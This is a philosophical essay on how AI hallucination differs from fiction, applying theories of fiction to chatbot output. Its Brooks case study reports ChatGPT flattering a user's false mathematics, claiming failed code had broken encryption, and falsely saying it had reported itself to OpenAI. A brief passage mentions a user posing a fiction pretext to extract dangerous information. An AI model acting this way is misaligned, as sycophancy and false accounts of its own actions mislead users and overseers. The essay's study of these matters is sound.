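Friend treats fiction and non-fiction as genres, and thinks several considerations determine where a work belongs, none of which is decisive. Some are features that readers expect in a genre, such as invented events and names that refer to nobody, which are usual in fiction, or assertions and an effort to be accurate, which are usual in non-fiction. Others are the genre the author meant to write in and the practices of the time. Tacitus counts as a historian despite his inventions because he meant to write history and his readers knew that historians made up speeches. The same books might have counted as fiction if someone had written them in the mid-twentieth century.

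The author's intention is therefore one consideration among several. Friend's theory seems to allow a text that no one intended as fiction to count as fiction if it has enough of the usual features and people have an established practice of treating such texts as stories.

### A story on request

In the earlier example, a user requests a story about a lonely archivist, and the model invents Dorothea Wexcombe for it. The table shows what each theory implies about the rock with the three bears, and who might supply what the theory requires for the model's story.

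| Theory | What makes a text fiction | The rock | Who could supply it for the model's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | A writer pretends to assert | Not fiction | The model, if it can pretend, or a user who tells the story to others |
| Currie and Stock | A maker intends an audience to imagine the content | Not fiction | The model, if it has intentions, or a user who passes the story on |
| Lewis | Someone tells it as a story | Not fiction | The model, if it can tell a story, or a user who retells it |
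| Walton | It functions as a prop in make-believe | Fiction | The readers and the practice of storytelling |
| Friend | Several considerations, none decisive | Unclear | The user's request and the practice of storytelling |

The user wants something to imagine, but didn't choose the sentences and doesn't know what they are until they appear. If Stock's theory treated the user as the author, it would be true in the story that the archivist is lonely, because the user asked for that, but not that the archivist reads Wexcombe, whom the user had never thought of. This can't be right, since the story describes the archivist reading her. A defender of the theory could appeal to a general intention, such as "imagine whatever this text describes". Queneau presumably had such an intention for the sonnets he never read.

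Developers may also have a general intention of this kind, because they want their models to write stories. But they want the same models to give answers that people can believe, so their intentions don't determine which purpose an output serves until someone makes a request.

A user who posts the story online under the heading "short story" invites other people to imagine its content and intends them to recognise the invitation. On Currie's theory, that act could make the posted text fiction even if the model's original output was not.

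Whether the model itself could intend to tell a story depends on what counts as an intention. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) cite experiments in which researchers found internal states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish or finding an antonym. The researchers could make a model start or stop the task by altering these states. Williams and Bayne suggest that such states may play part of the role that intentions play in people. A similar state for storytelling would be some evidence that a model can intend to tell a story, but not that it intends a reader to recognise that intention.

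Walton's and Friend's accounts don't require any of this. People read such texts as stories, and the user's request places this one in a familiar genre. Tillman and Spencer left open how a model would have to engage with the practice of storytelling to produce a character. Friend's account suggests that it could be enough for the model to respond to a request for a story with a text that has the usual features of one.

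A story that a model writes on request is therefore fiction under Walton's theory and very probably under Friend's. Under the other theories, it is fiction only if the model has the right intentions or a person adopts the story as their own.

### Is the conversation itself make-believe?

Some philosophers think every conversation with a chatbot involves pretence, even when the user wants facts. According to Fintan Mallory's fictionalism (2023), chatbots can't literally assert anything, but users make believe that they do. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) explain this with Walton's distinction between two uses of pretence. A child who pretends that a couch is a fire engine is interested in the imaginary fire engine. Someone who tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there is also pretending, but only to point out some real stars. Mallory thinks talking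 to a chatbot is like the second case, because users treat the output as a speaker's words in order to learn about the world.

On Mallory's view, factual answers are not stories. A user who asks how medieval Lübeck paid for its walls pretends only that there is a speaker. The answer is still about the real Lübeck, and it is wrong if it cites a historian who doesn't exist. A user who asks for a story also imagines that the speaker is pretending to assert things.

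One difficulty is that many users don't seem to be pretending. Magnus and colleagues answer that the pretence needn't be conscious. People who talk about Orion's belt don't think about a mythical hunter either, but if challenged they would admit there is no hunter. Some users, however, would insist that the chatbot really told them something, and it is more natural to call them mistaken than to say they are pretending.

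Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts chatbots on a level with calculators. Mallory sees no deep difference between them in their ability to perform speech acts, and says only that chatbots are better props. Williams and Bayne think there is a real difference, because a chatbot can defend and explain a statement, and can withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) describes chatbots as role-playing. On this view, a model that answers a factual question plays the part of a helpful assistant who believes the answer. Because the next token is a random draw, the model at each point plays a set of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than a single fixed one.

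Shanahan is wary of saying that a simple chatbot has beliefs, because it can't check its words against the world and correct them. But he thinks tools such as web browsers narrow the gap between playing a part and doing the real thing, as when a chatbot playing an assistant sends a real email.

Role play alone doesn't make a text fiction. A hotel receptionist who plays a cheerful person all day still makes a mistake if she sends a guest to the wrong floor. When Doyle pretends to be Dr Watson, he writes fiction because he and his readers understand that Watson's statements aren't claims about real events. People who ask a chatbot for facts have no such understanding about its answers.

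In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the characters in chatbot conversations may really have minds. They start with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard called Cadenza. Callum can predict what the Queen will do by considering what she wants. But he can predict it at least as well by considering what Roberta wants and how she understands the Queen, so he doesn't need to suppose that the Queen has a mind of her own.

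Keeling and Street think this explanation fails for chatbots. Several models, or several copies of one, may contribute to a single conversation, so the character may not have a single player behind it. They also reject the idea that users are merely pretending, as the castaway Chuck does in the film *Cast Away* when he talks to a volleyball called Wilson. Users can check their predictions about a chatbot's character against its replies, but Chuck would have no way to check a prediction about Wilson's moods. Keeling and Street conclude that the character's mind emerges from the exchange between user and model.

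This argument, like the one that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, depends on interpretationism, which Keeling and Street don't claim to have proved. They also say that their characters are a different sort of thing from fictional characters such as Frodo Baggins. If they are right, the character in the conversation might have the intentions that Searle and Currie require of an author, and its stories could be fiction. Its factual answers would then be closer to sincere statements, and if one of them mentioned a historian who doesn't exist, that would be the character's mistake.

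### Do chatbots assert anything?

If chatbots can't assert, it is hard to see how they could pretend to assert, or how a false answer could break any commitment. Williams and Bayne give three reasons to think they can. First, developers train chatbots to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories. Researchers who worry about hallucination assume that only some outputs present things as facts, which is why false statements in a requested story bother them less. Third, chatbots behave much like speakers when someone questions what they have written.

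The objections to the view that chatbots can make assertions are that they don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, can't reliably track what other people think, and aren't subject to the norms of assertion. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn defend a version of the last objection, arguing that anyone who can assert must have something to lose by being wrong. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself when enough people press a button to report a bad reading. It responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it, and they think the same is true of current chatbots.

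Another proposal is that a chatbot asserts on someone else's behalf, like a child whose father sends her to buy flour. Williams and Bayne reply that usually nobody has decided what the chatbot will say, so there is no one in the father's position. The proposal works better for an organisation that endorses everything its chatbot writes, such as a police department that uses one to issue traffic fines.

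Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are "proto-asserters". When a toddler answers the question "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!", it isn't clear whether she has asserted anything. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only in part. They think the same is true of chatbots, though with different strengths and weaknesses. For example, researchers have found patterns inside some models that track whether a statement is true, and by altering these patterns they could make the models treat false statements as true. This resembles part of what beliefs do.

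Williams and Bayne's position is a sensible response to mixed evidence, but it leaves open how much of each ability a proto-asserter needs. If the thermometer also has some of these abilities, they need a reason not to call it a proto-asserter. Their position also suggests that chatbots might be able to pretend in part. A chatbot that writes a story and, when asked, explains that the archivist isn't real shows some of the behaviour we expect of a storyteller.

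### Is everything a model writes hallucination, or fiction?

In December 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in a post on X that hallucinating is, in a sense, all that language models do. He described them as dream machines that users direct with prompts. Most of the dreams turn out to be useful, and people speak of hallucination only when one of them is false. The argument behind this idea can be set out as follows:

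1. A model produces true answers, false answers and stories by the same process.
2. When this process produces a false answer, the result is a hallucination.
3. If the same process produces two texts, they are texts of the same kind.
4. Therefore everything a model writes is a hallucination.

We can conclude instead that everything a model writes is fiction by changing only the second premise, to "When this process produces a story, the result is fiction."

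The first premise is true at the level of next-token prediction, though a model that copies a citation from a retrieved document uses better evidence than one that composes a new citation. The third premise is false. If it were true, everything a model writes would be an accurate report, because the same process sometimes produces one.

Walton's two rocks are another counterexample, because the same kind of erosion produced both but only one works as a story. Similarly, Searle holds that a reporter's and a novelist's acts of writing sentences are indistinguishable. In his view, the novelist's text is fiction because the novelist intends to invoke the conventions of storytelling.

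Even if models never assert anything, it doesn't follow that all their output is fiction, because a sentence can be neither an assertion nor fiction. Williams and Bayne mention someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. This person is neither asserting anything nor telling a story. None of the theories above implies that an answer is fiction just because a model wrote it. Walton's theory most readily counts texts without authors as fiction, but people who use an answer to find a court case aren't using it as a prop for imagining one.

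Karpathy distinguished the model from the assistant that developers build around it, and said that the assistant does have a hallucination problem, which developers should fix. His claim about models is a useful reminder that they don't use a special faulty process when they make something up, but it doesn't show that a false answer and a short story are the same kind of text.

### Hallucination as imagination

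Some researchers want to use language models' tendency to invent. Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025), in *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, trained a small Llama model on 5,000 examples of surreal and poetic writing. In one example, a mythical creature that can taste colours describes the taste of a supernova. They also built a mixed-reality version that uses a headset to display the things the model describes as objects in the user's room. Ten people tried the system, and many said that its odd suggestions gave them new ideas. The paper reports no comparison with an ordinary model, so it isn't clear how much the special training contributed.

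They compare the system to stage magic, where the audience agrees to be deceived. They want designers to label invented output clearly and get users' consent, and they suggest separate "imaginative" and "factual" modes. Much like Searle's conventions, such labels would let users know which commitments to expect. But if a user knowingly asks for something imaginary, most people wouldn't call the result a hallucination. The proposal's name therefore blurs the distinction between imagination and error that the proposal relies on.

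## Whether hallucination can be told apart from fiction: the arguments and the hard cases

Most people would call the sentence about Dorothea Wexcombe fiction if a model wrote it in a story a user had requested, and a hallucination if a model gave it to a user writing an essay. Anyone who wants to keep this distinction has to explain what the difference is, because the words are the same, the same model can write both, and Wexcombe doesn't exist in either case.

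### The argument for a distinction

1. A text, or part of one, is fiction if it invites people to imagine what it describes and doesn't invite them to believe it.
2. An answer to a factual question invites the person who asked to believe it.
3. The same words can invite imagining in one setting and belief in another.
4. False or unsupported output is a hallucination if it invites belief, and not otherwise.
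5. Therefore the same words can be fiction in one setting and a hallucination in another.

Philosophers often define fiction as work that directs its audience to imagine its content. Chasid reports that they tend to accept this definition while admitting its defects and modifying it. One defect is that nonfiction such as Shackleton's account of Antarctica also invites imagining, so the first premise depends mostly on its clause about belief. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) quotes the narrative theorist Richard Walsh, who has a similar idea. He says a statement in fiction may happen to be true, but its literal truth "is not the point".

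The premise about factual answers is more controversial. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate language that its makers constructed, rather than directly representing the world, and that people mostly use it to generate fictitious instances of that class. On this view, the essay writer received a made-up example of a scholarly answer, like a sample letter in a textbook. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, likewise holds that chatbot output is literally meaningless and has meaning only within a game of make-believe.

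But in Mallory's account the make-believe is about the speaker, and people still use the answers to learn facts. If Siri gives the wrong time for a film, the user still misses the film. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) replies similarly to Ruyant that the same words can be correct in the game of make-believe and false about the world. An answer can therefore invite belief even if everyone is only pretending that there is a speaker.

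No one has to intend the invitation, either. If the wind turns a signpost, drivers who follow it haven't misunderstood what signposts are for, even though nobody meant to send them the wrong way.

### The argument against

1. Whether someone's words are fiction or a false claim depends on what the speaker intends.
2. Language models have no intentions.
3. So nothing a model does makes its output one rather than the other.
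4. Nothing in the wording marks the difference either.
5. Therefore there is no real difference between a model's hallucinations and its fiction.

The premise about intention is true of lies but not of errors. Searle and Currie accept it for fiction, but Walton doesn't. Mallory supports Walton with the example of an actor who stabs Caesar with a banana. The banana can serve as a dagger in the play regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended.

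The claim that models have no intentions is also open to dispute. If it is true, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues, nothing settles what a model's ambiguous sentences mean, so the model asserts nothing by producing them. When a person says "he" after the sentence "Sita told David a joke", by contrast, her intention settles whether she means David or another man she is pointing at.

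If a language model's output is meaningless, it can't be false, so an invented legal precedent wouldn't be an error. It can't tell a story either. A critic of the distinction between hallucination and fiction shouldn't want a conclusion this strong. The critic could reply that errors and stories arise when people read meaning into the output. But a lawyer looking for a precedent and a child listening to a bedtime story use the text differently, so the distinction would still exist for readers.

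Novels and non-fiction differ measurably in wording. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) studies BERT, an early language model trained on novels as well as Wikipedia. BERT predicts some words, including "eyes", "know" and "want", better than a version trained without the novels. This roughly matches earlier research that found more language about bodies and thinking in contemporary novels than in non-fiction. But these differences are only tendencies, and a short passage may show none of them. The sentence about Wexcombe reads like non-fiction even in the story, because there the archivist is reading a history book.

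The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all the premises were true. A perfect forgery looks just like a real banknote, but it is still a forgery because it didn't come from the mint. The premises show at most that nobody can tell hallucination from fiction from the output alone. That is still a problem for anyone who wants software to find hallucinations in text of unknown origin.

### Four criteria

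If the words don't settle the matter, we need other evidence.

The simplest way to tell hallucination from fiction is to check what the user asked for. Xu and colleagues used a version of this test when they decided which datasets required factual accuracy. Anyone with a record of the conversation can usually apply it.

Another possible criterion is what the setting invites readers to do. The setting includes the surrounding text, any labels, and where people find the work. What it invites can differ from how a particular reader reacts. Mallory points out that people sometimes mistake fiction for non-fiction, and the reverse, which would be impossible if their own belief decided which it was.

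A third criterion is the model's internal state. A sentence would be fiction if that state marked it as part of a story, and a claim if the state marked it as true of the world. Dung and Thormann (2026) discuss the related problem of what evidence would distinguish role-play from genuine agency, for example when a model describes its stage fright.

Finally, someone can challenge the speaker. According to Magnus and colleagues, people engaged in make-believe can recognise the fiction if someone questions it. Williams and Bayne note that we expect a person who has made a claim to defend it or take it back. A novelist who gets a letter asking where to buy Wexcombe's book can reply that she made it up.

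These criteria test only whether words invite belief, but whether the words count as hallucination also depends on whether they are true or supported.

### When a story contains a claim, and a claim concerns a story

Suppose a user asks in which story Sherlock Holmes solves a murder by reading a salt merchant's ledger. The model names "The Adventure of the Salt Ledger", says that Conan Doyle published it in 1904, and summarises the plot. Doyle wrote no such story. The characters are fictional, but the user asked what Doyle wrote, and both the request and the setting require a true answer. This is a hallucination about fiction, and a rule that excused all output about fictional characters would miss it.

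If the user had asked for a new Holmes story in Doyle's style, the same plot would have been fiction. The model might print Doyle's name under the title, and the user would understand the byline as part of the imitation. If the user then posted the story on a website as a lost work by Doyle, the plot would still be fiction, but the user would be falsely claiming that Doyle wrote it.

A story can make false statements about a real person without being a hallucination. For example, a user might request a comic story in which the living mayor of a town secretly sells the town clock. Mallory follows Walton in holding that fiction can be about real things, so that *A Tale of Two Cities* is about the actual Paris and not a fictional double. The comic story is therefore about the actual mayor. It describes him doing something he never did, but it doesn't invite anyone to believe he did it. It could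 still be cruel, or damage his reputation if someone shared it without saying it was fiction.

Background details are harder to classify. People often learn facts from fiction, and in Mallory's example someone who watches the film *Fargo* comes to believe that Fargo is in North Dakota. A wrong election year in the story about the mayor probably doesn't matter, but it could count as an error in a biographical novel that readers use to learn about his career. The request for a story doesn't specify which details have to be accurate.

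A request for fiction can also be insincere. In a lawsuit that Roine and colleagues discuss, a user sometimes told ChatGPT that he needed dangerous information to write fiction, when he meant to act on it. A test based only on the request would classify the answer as fiction, even though the user was relying on it as fact.

An invented source inside a story is usually harmless, as when the lonely archivist reads *The Toll-Keepers of Lübeck*. A footnote citing the book could be harmless too, since novelists sometimes invent footnotes as part of the story. But suppose the model finishes the story, adds the heading "Further reading", and lists the book there among real histories of Lübeck. The user asked for a story, which suggests that the entry is fiction. The setting suggests that it is a hallucination, and is the better guide here, because a user who sees the list and looks for the book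 in a library hasn't misread anything.

### An invented battle and a lucky citation

"When did the Battle for Wagner take place?" is a request for a fact, although Jung and Gonen made up the battle for their test. A model that answers "in 1813" is hallucinating. But if a user had spent an hour inventing a kingdom with the model, the same question would be a request for the next detail. The question presupposes that the battle took place in both cases, so we have to count the whole conversation as part of the request to classify the answer.

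A model may go along with a question's presupposition whether it is asked for fiction or for facts. *Shared Imagination* (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions about invented concepts, with an option saying that the concept does not exist. The models chose this option more often when they saw the question alone than when it followed a paragraph describing the concept. Accepting the paragraph would be right in a game of invention but a mistake in a test of facts. The models tested date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

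Challenging a chatbot about a made-up claim can fail because the chatbot may make up an explanation for it. In February 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot who had trained it, and it named Alice, Bob and Carol. Roine and colleagues point out that textbooks often use these names in examples. Roose asked for their last names, which presupposed that they were real people, and the chatbot supplied Smith, Jones and Lee with an anecdote about each. He then asked whether these were their real names, since he couldn't find them on the companies' websites. The chatbot agreed that they weren't, and said that its trainers were hiding their identities from it.

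A different difficulty arises when a model puts together an author, title, journal and year without having any record of such a paper, and the paper happens to exist. The request and the setting both give the reader reason to believe the citation, so it isn't fiction. It also isn't false, so it is not a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' formula, though it is one under definitions that include unsupported output. Pilcher and Tütüncü allow for something similar when they say that hallucinations may occasionally turn out to be unrecognised facts.

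Challenging the model won't reveal that a citation was correct only by luck. If the model has a search tool, it will find the paper and use it to support the citation, although it had no evidence when it wrote the citation. Only its internal state, or some other record of how it produced the text, could show that the evidence came later. This may not matter to a student who just needs the paper, but it should matter to someone deciding whether to trust the model's next citation.

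### Allan Brooks and Lawrence

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Toronto-area recruiter, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He spent 300 hours in the conversation over the next three weeks, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, which ChatGPT called Chronoarithmics, and that it could break the encryption that protects payments. He called the chatbot Lawrence, after his friends' joke that he would one day be rich enough to have a British butler of that name.

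The butler was make-believe, but ChatGPT presented the mathematics as real. When Brooks wanted proof, it wrote real programs that made little progress on the encryption, then reported that they had succeeded.

Mallory distinguishes belief from imagination by whether a person has the other concerns that the belief would bring. He discusses a famous story about ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. When Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, he thought she had been deluded. Mallory doubts this, because someone who really took the program for a person would also have worried about things like whether it was right to switch it off at night. Brooks did act on his belief. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and telephoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026),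 he also began peeking through his curtains before going out, expecting a black van.

Roine and colleagues think Brooks was persuaded partly by the roles in the conversation, with him as the lone inventor and Lawrence as his brilliant helper. These roles came from familiar kinds of story and made Lawrence's claims seem credible. This plausibly explains why he believed the claims, but it doesn't make them fiction in Walsh's sense. Brooks wanted to know whether they were true, and he asked for a reality check more than 50 times. On 13 May he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a "role-playing loop". It replied that it was not role-playing and that he was not hallucinating. From then on, if not before, both his requests and the setting required truthful answers.

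Each challenge produced the same verdict until 24 May, when Brooks described his discovery to Google's Gemini in a new conversation. Gemini said the chance that it was real was close to zero. When Brooks took this back to ChatGPT, it first defended the work and then admitted, "It was just words". The answer of 13 May would have led someone relying on it to conclude that Lawrence was making sincere claims, and the answer of 24 May that it had been simulating all along. Neither answer is good evidence of what produced the earlier messages.

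Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors who keep adding to a scene. Stafford's *“Yes, and” mode* gives the simpler example of a chatbot that says it has thought of an object for the user to guess. The chatbot needn't have chosen one, because it only has to keep its answers consistent, and those answers narrow down what the object could be as the game goes on. If the user asks what the object was at the start, the chatbot may therefore be choosing one only then.

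To test whether other chatbots would have done better, the Times reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation to continue. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, so Gemini's earlier scepticism was probably due largely to being given the whole claim for the first time in a fresh conversation. After ChatGPT confessed, Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. It falsely said that it had done so and that a real person was reviewing the case. Milton reports that ChatGPT had no way to do this, as OpenAI confirmed.

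Osler argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) that people can hallucinate with AI in such interactions, because the person and the chatbot develop the false belief together. She acknowledges that most of her examples look more like delusions than hallucinations. Her account fits how Brooks supplied a vague idea about numbers changing over time and ChatGPT supplied praise and applications. But ChatGPT alone produced the false report about encryption, and Brooks lacked the training to check it. We can call that report a hallucination without deciding how to describe his state of mind.

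### The phantom reference

The other documented case began years before ChatGPT. The scientific publisher Elsevier used to give authors this example of how to format a reference: J. Van der Geer, J.A.J. Hanraads and R.A. Lupton, "The art of writing a scientific article", *Journal of Science Communications*, 2000. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) recounts that Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics, noticed it because he had a former colleague called John van de Geer. He looked for the article and found that it didn't exist. There was an Italian *Journal of Science Communication*, but it started only in 2002, and the example cites volume 163 from 2000.

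In October 2017 the Web of Science, a large citation database, listed 398 works that cited the article. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, put the total at over 500.

Nearly 90% of the 398 were conference papers. Harzing found a conference template laid out as a whole paper, with the sample reference at the end. She concluded that authors had typed their own text over the template and forgotten to delete the reference. This doesn't fully explain the roughly forty papers that appeared in established journals. Harzing could open 12 of the 20 most-cited works on the list, and eight of them cited the reference in support of a statement unrelated to writing articles, such as one about semiconductors, blood pressure or resistance to cancer drugs. She suspects that numbered references made the error hard to spot and that faulty software may have contributed.

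In Elsevier's instructions, the Van der Geer reference was a sample. It wasn't fiction, because nobody was supposed to imagine Van der Geer writing, and it wasn't a false claim, because nobody was supposed to believe that he had written anything. It closely fits Ruyant's description of model output as a fictitious instance of appropriate language that has real effects when people adopt it. It became an error when it appeared in the reference list of a published paper, where readers expect real sources. The setting explains this change better than the authors' intentions do, because most of them probably never meant to cite it.

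No model was involved, so this was not a hallucination. If a model repeats the reference today, Bang and colleagues would call the output a factual error rather than a hallucination, since the reference probably appears many times in the training data.

### Can a repeated reference become a myth?

Salmón counts any mistaken theory that people have believed as a myth, so a mythical article would need believers. The phantom reference seems to have had very few. For *The “phantom reference”* (2017), Retraction Watch contacted several researchers who had cited it, and all of them said the citation was some kind of mistake. One thought the phantom reference had replaced a similar, correct one. The clearest believer is Kroonenberg, who was briefly intrigued that his colleague had a "hidden side" as a writer on academic style. On Salmón's view, his belief might be enough to create a mythical article.

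A myth, in the ordinary sense, also has content that people pass on. Astronomers calculated an orbit for Vulcan, and readers of the Bible knew what the Israelites supposedly did for Moloch. Van der Geer and his co-authors never said anything about writing that people could repeat. Harzing (2025) uses the word "myth" more fittingly in *How click-bait was transformed into “fact” through poor academic referencing practices*, for a claim that academics keep believing after careless referencing helped to establish it.

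A reference that a model invents could become either a phantom reference or a myth. If historians merely copy *The Toll-Keepers of Lübeck* from one bibliography to the next, it will be another phantom reference. If they start writing that Wexcombe showed how salt paid for the walls, and other historians defend or attack her argument, they will share a mistaken belief with some content, which could fairly be called a myth. The book still wouldn't have become fiction, because none of these historians would be inviting readers to imagine it.

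Repetition makes the error harder to detect, but the number of mentions is a poor measure of how many people believe it. After Harzing and Kroonenberg's paper, newspapers in several countries reported on the phantom reference to tell readers that the cited article didn't exist.

### Comparing the criteria

The table shows whether the words are fiction or a claim under each criterion. For the phantom reference, the writers who cited it take the place of the model. "Unknown" means nobody has reported the internal evidence needed to decide.

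| Case | What the user asked for | What the setting invites | What the model represents | Response to a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wexcombe in a requested story | Fiction | Fiction | Unknown | Fiction, if the model says it made her up |
| Wexcombe in an answer for an essay | Claim | Claim | Unknown | Claim, if the model defends her; otherwise unclear |
| Invented Holmes story credited to Doyle | Claim | Claim | Unknown | Claim, if the model defends the credit |
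| False statement about a real mayor in a comic story | Fiction | Fiction, while the label stays attached | Unknown | Fiction, if the model says it made it up |
| Invented book under "Further reading" after a story | Fiction | Claim | Unknown | Depends on the reply |
| Date of an invented battle | Claim, unless the user is inventing a world | Same as the request | Unknown | Depends on how the user asks |
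| Invented citation that matches a real paper | Claim | Claim | Unknown | Claim, with good evidence found later |
| Lawrence's report of broken encryption | Claim | Claim | Unknown | Claim until 24 May, then "just words" |
| Phantom reference in a published paper | No request | Claim | Usually no belief, it seems | Neither: a mistake |

The request and the setting agree in most of these cases. They differ when the purpose of the text changes, as it does at the heading "Further reading", or when someone moves the text to another setting, for example by posting a requested story on a news site without labeling it as fiction.

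The request can help distinguish hallucination from fiction only if someone has kept the conversation and is willing to show it. Sweeting's judgment on the false extradition precedents contains no such record, but the court could still see that the prosecution was presenting the citations as real, because they appeared in legal submissions.

Using the setting means deciding what readers are entitled to expect, which is difficult with chatbots. Roine and colleagues point out that novels have covers, theatres go dark before the play, and live role-players agree on safe words and talk the game over afterwards. A chatbot uses the same window for a fairy tale and a tax question. Anthony Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, wants developers to make clear to users that an AI agent is a fictional individual. That might have helped Brooks see Lawrence differently, but users who know a character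 is fictional still need to know whether to read its statements as fact or fiction. For example, children can learn correct arithmetic from a cartoon owl without believing the owl is real. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) also argues that comparing chatbots to interactive fiction doesn't resolve the ethical worries about them.

The internal criterion would be the most informative about causes, but it is the hardest to apply. Researchers have found signals of truth and familiarity in some models, but not a reliable sign that a model is treating a sentence as fiction. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that current models don't represent propositions as true or false at all, so there may be no such sign to find. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods for finding belief-like states inside models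 are too fragile and should be grounded in behaviour. Under this criterion alone, nobody could yet say whether *Jeziorski v Poland* was a hallucination or fiction.

Challenging the model takes little effort and sometimes works, but the reply is more output from the same model. That reply may be sycophantic or invented, or may just repeat the original claim. Brooks challenged ChatGPT dozens of times before he got a different answer, and a separate conversation gave him reason to persist. Michigan Public (2026) describes another user, James, who was convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot until he read a newspaper article about Brooks and recognised his own experience in it. Searching for a source is a better way to find out whether it exists than asking the model that supplied it.
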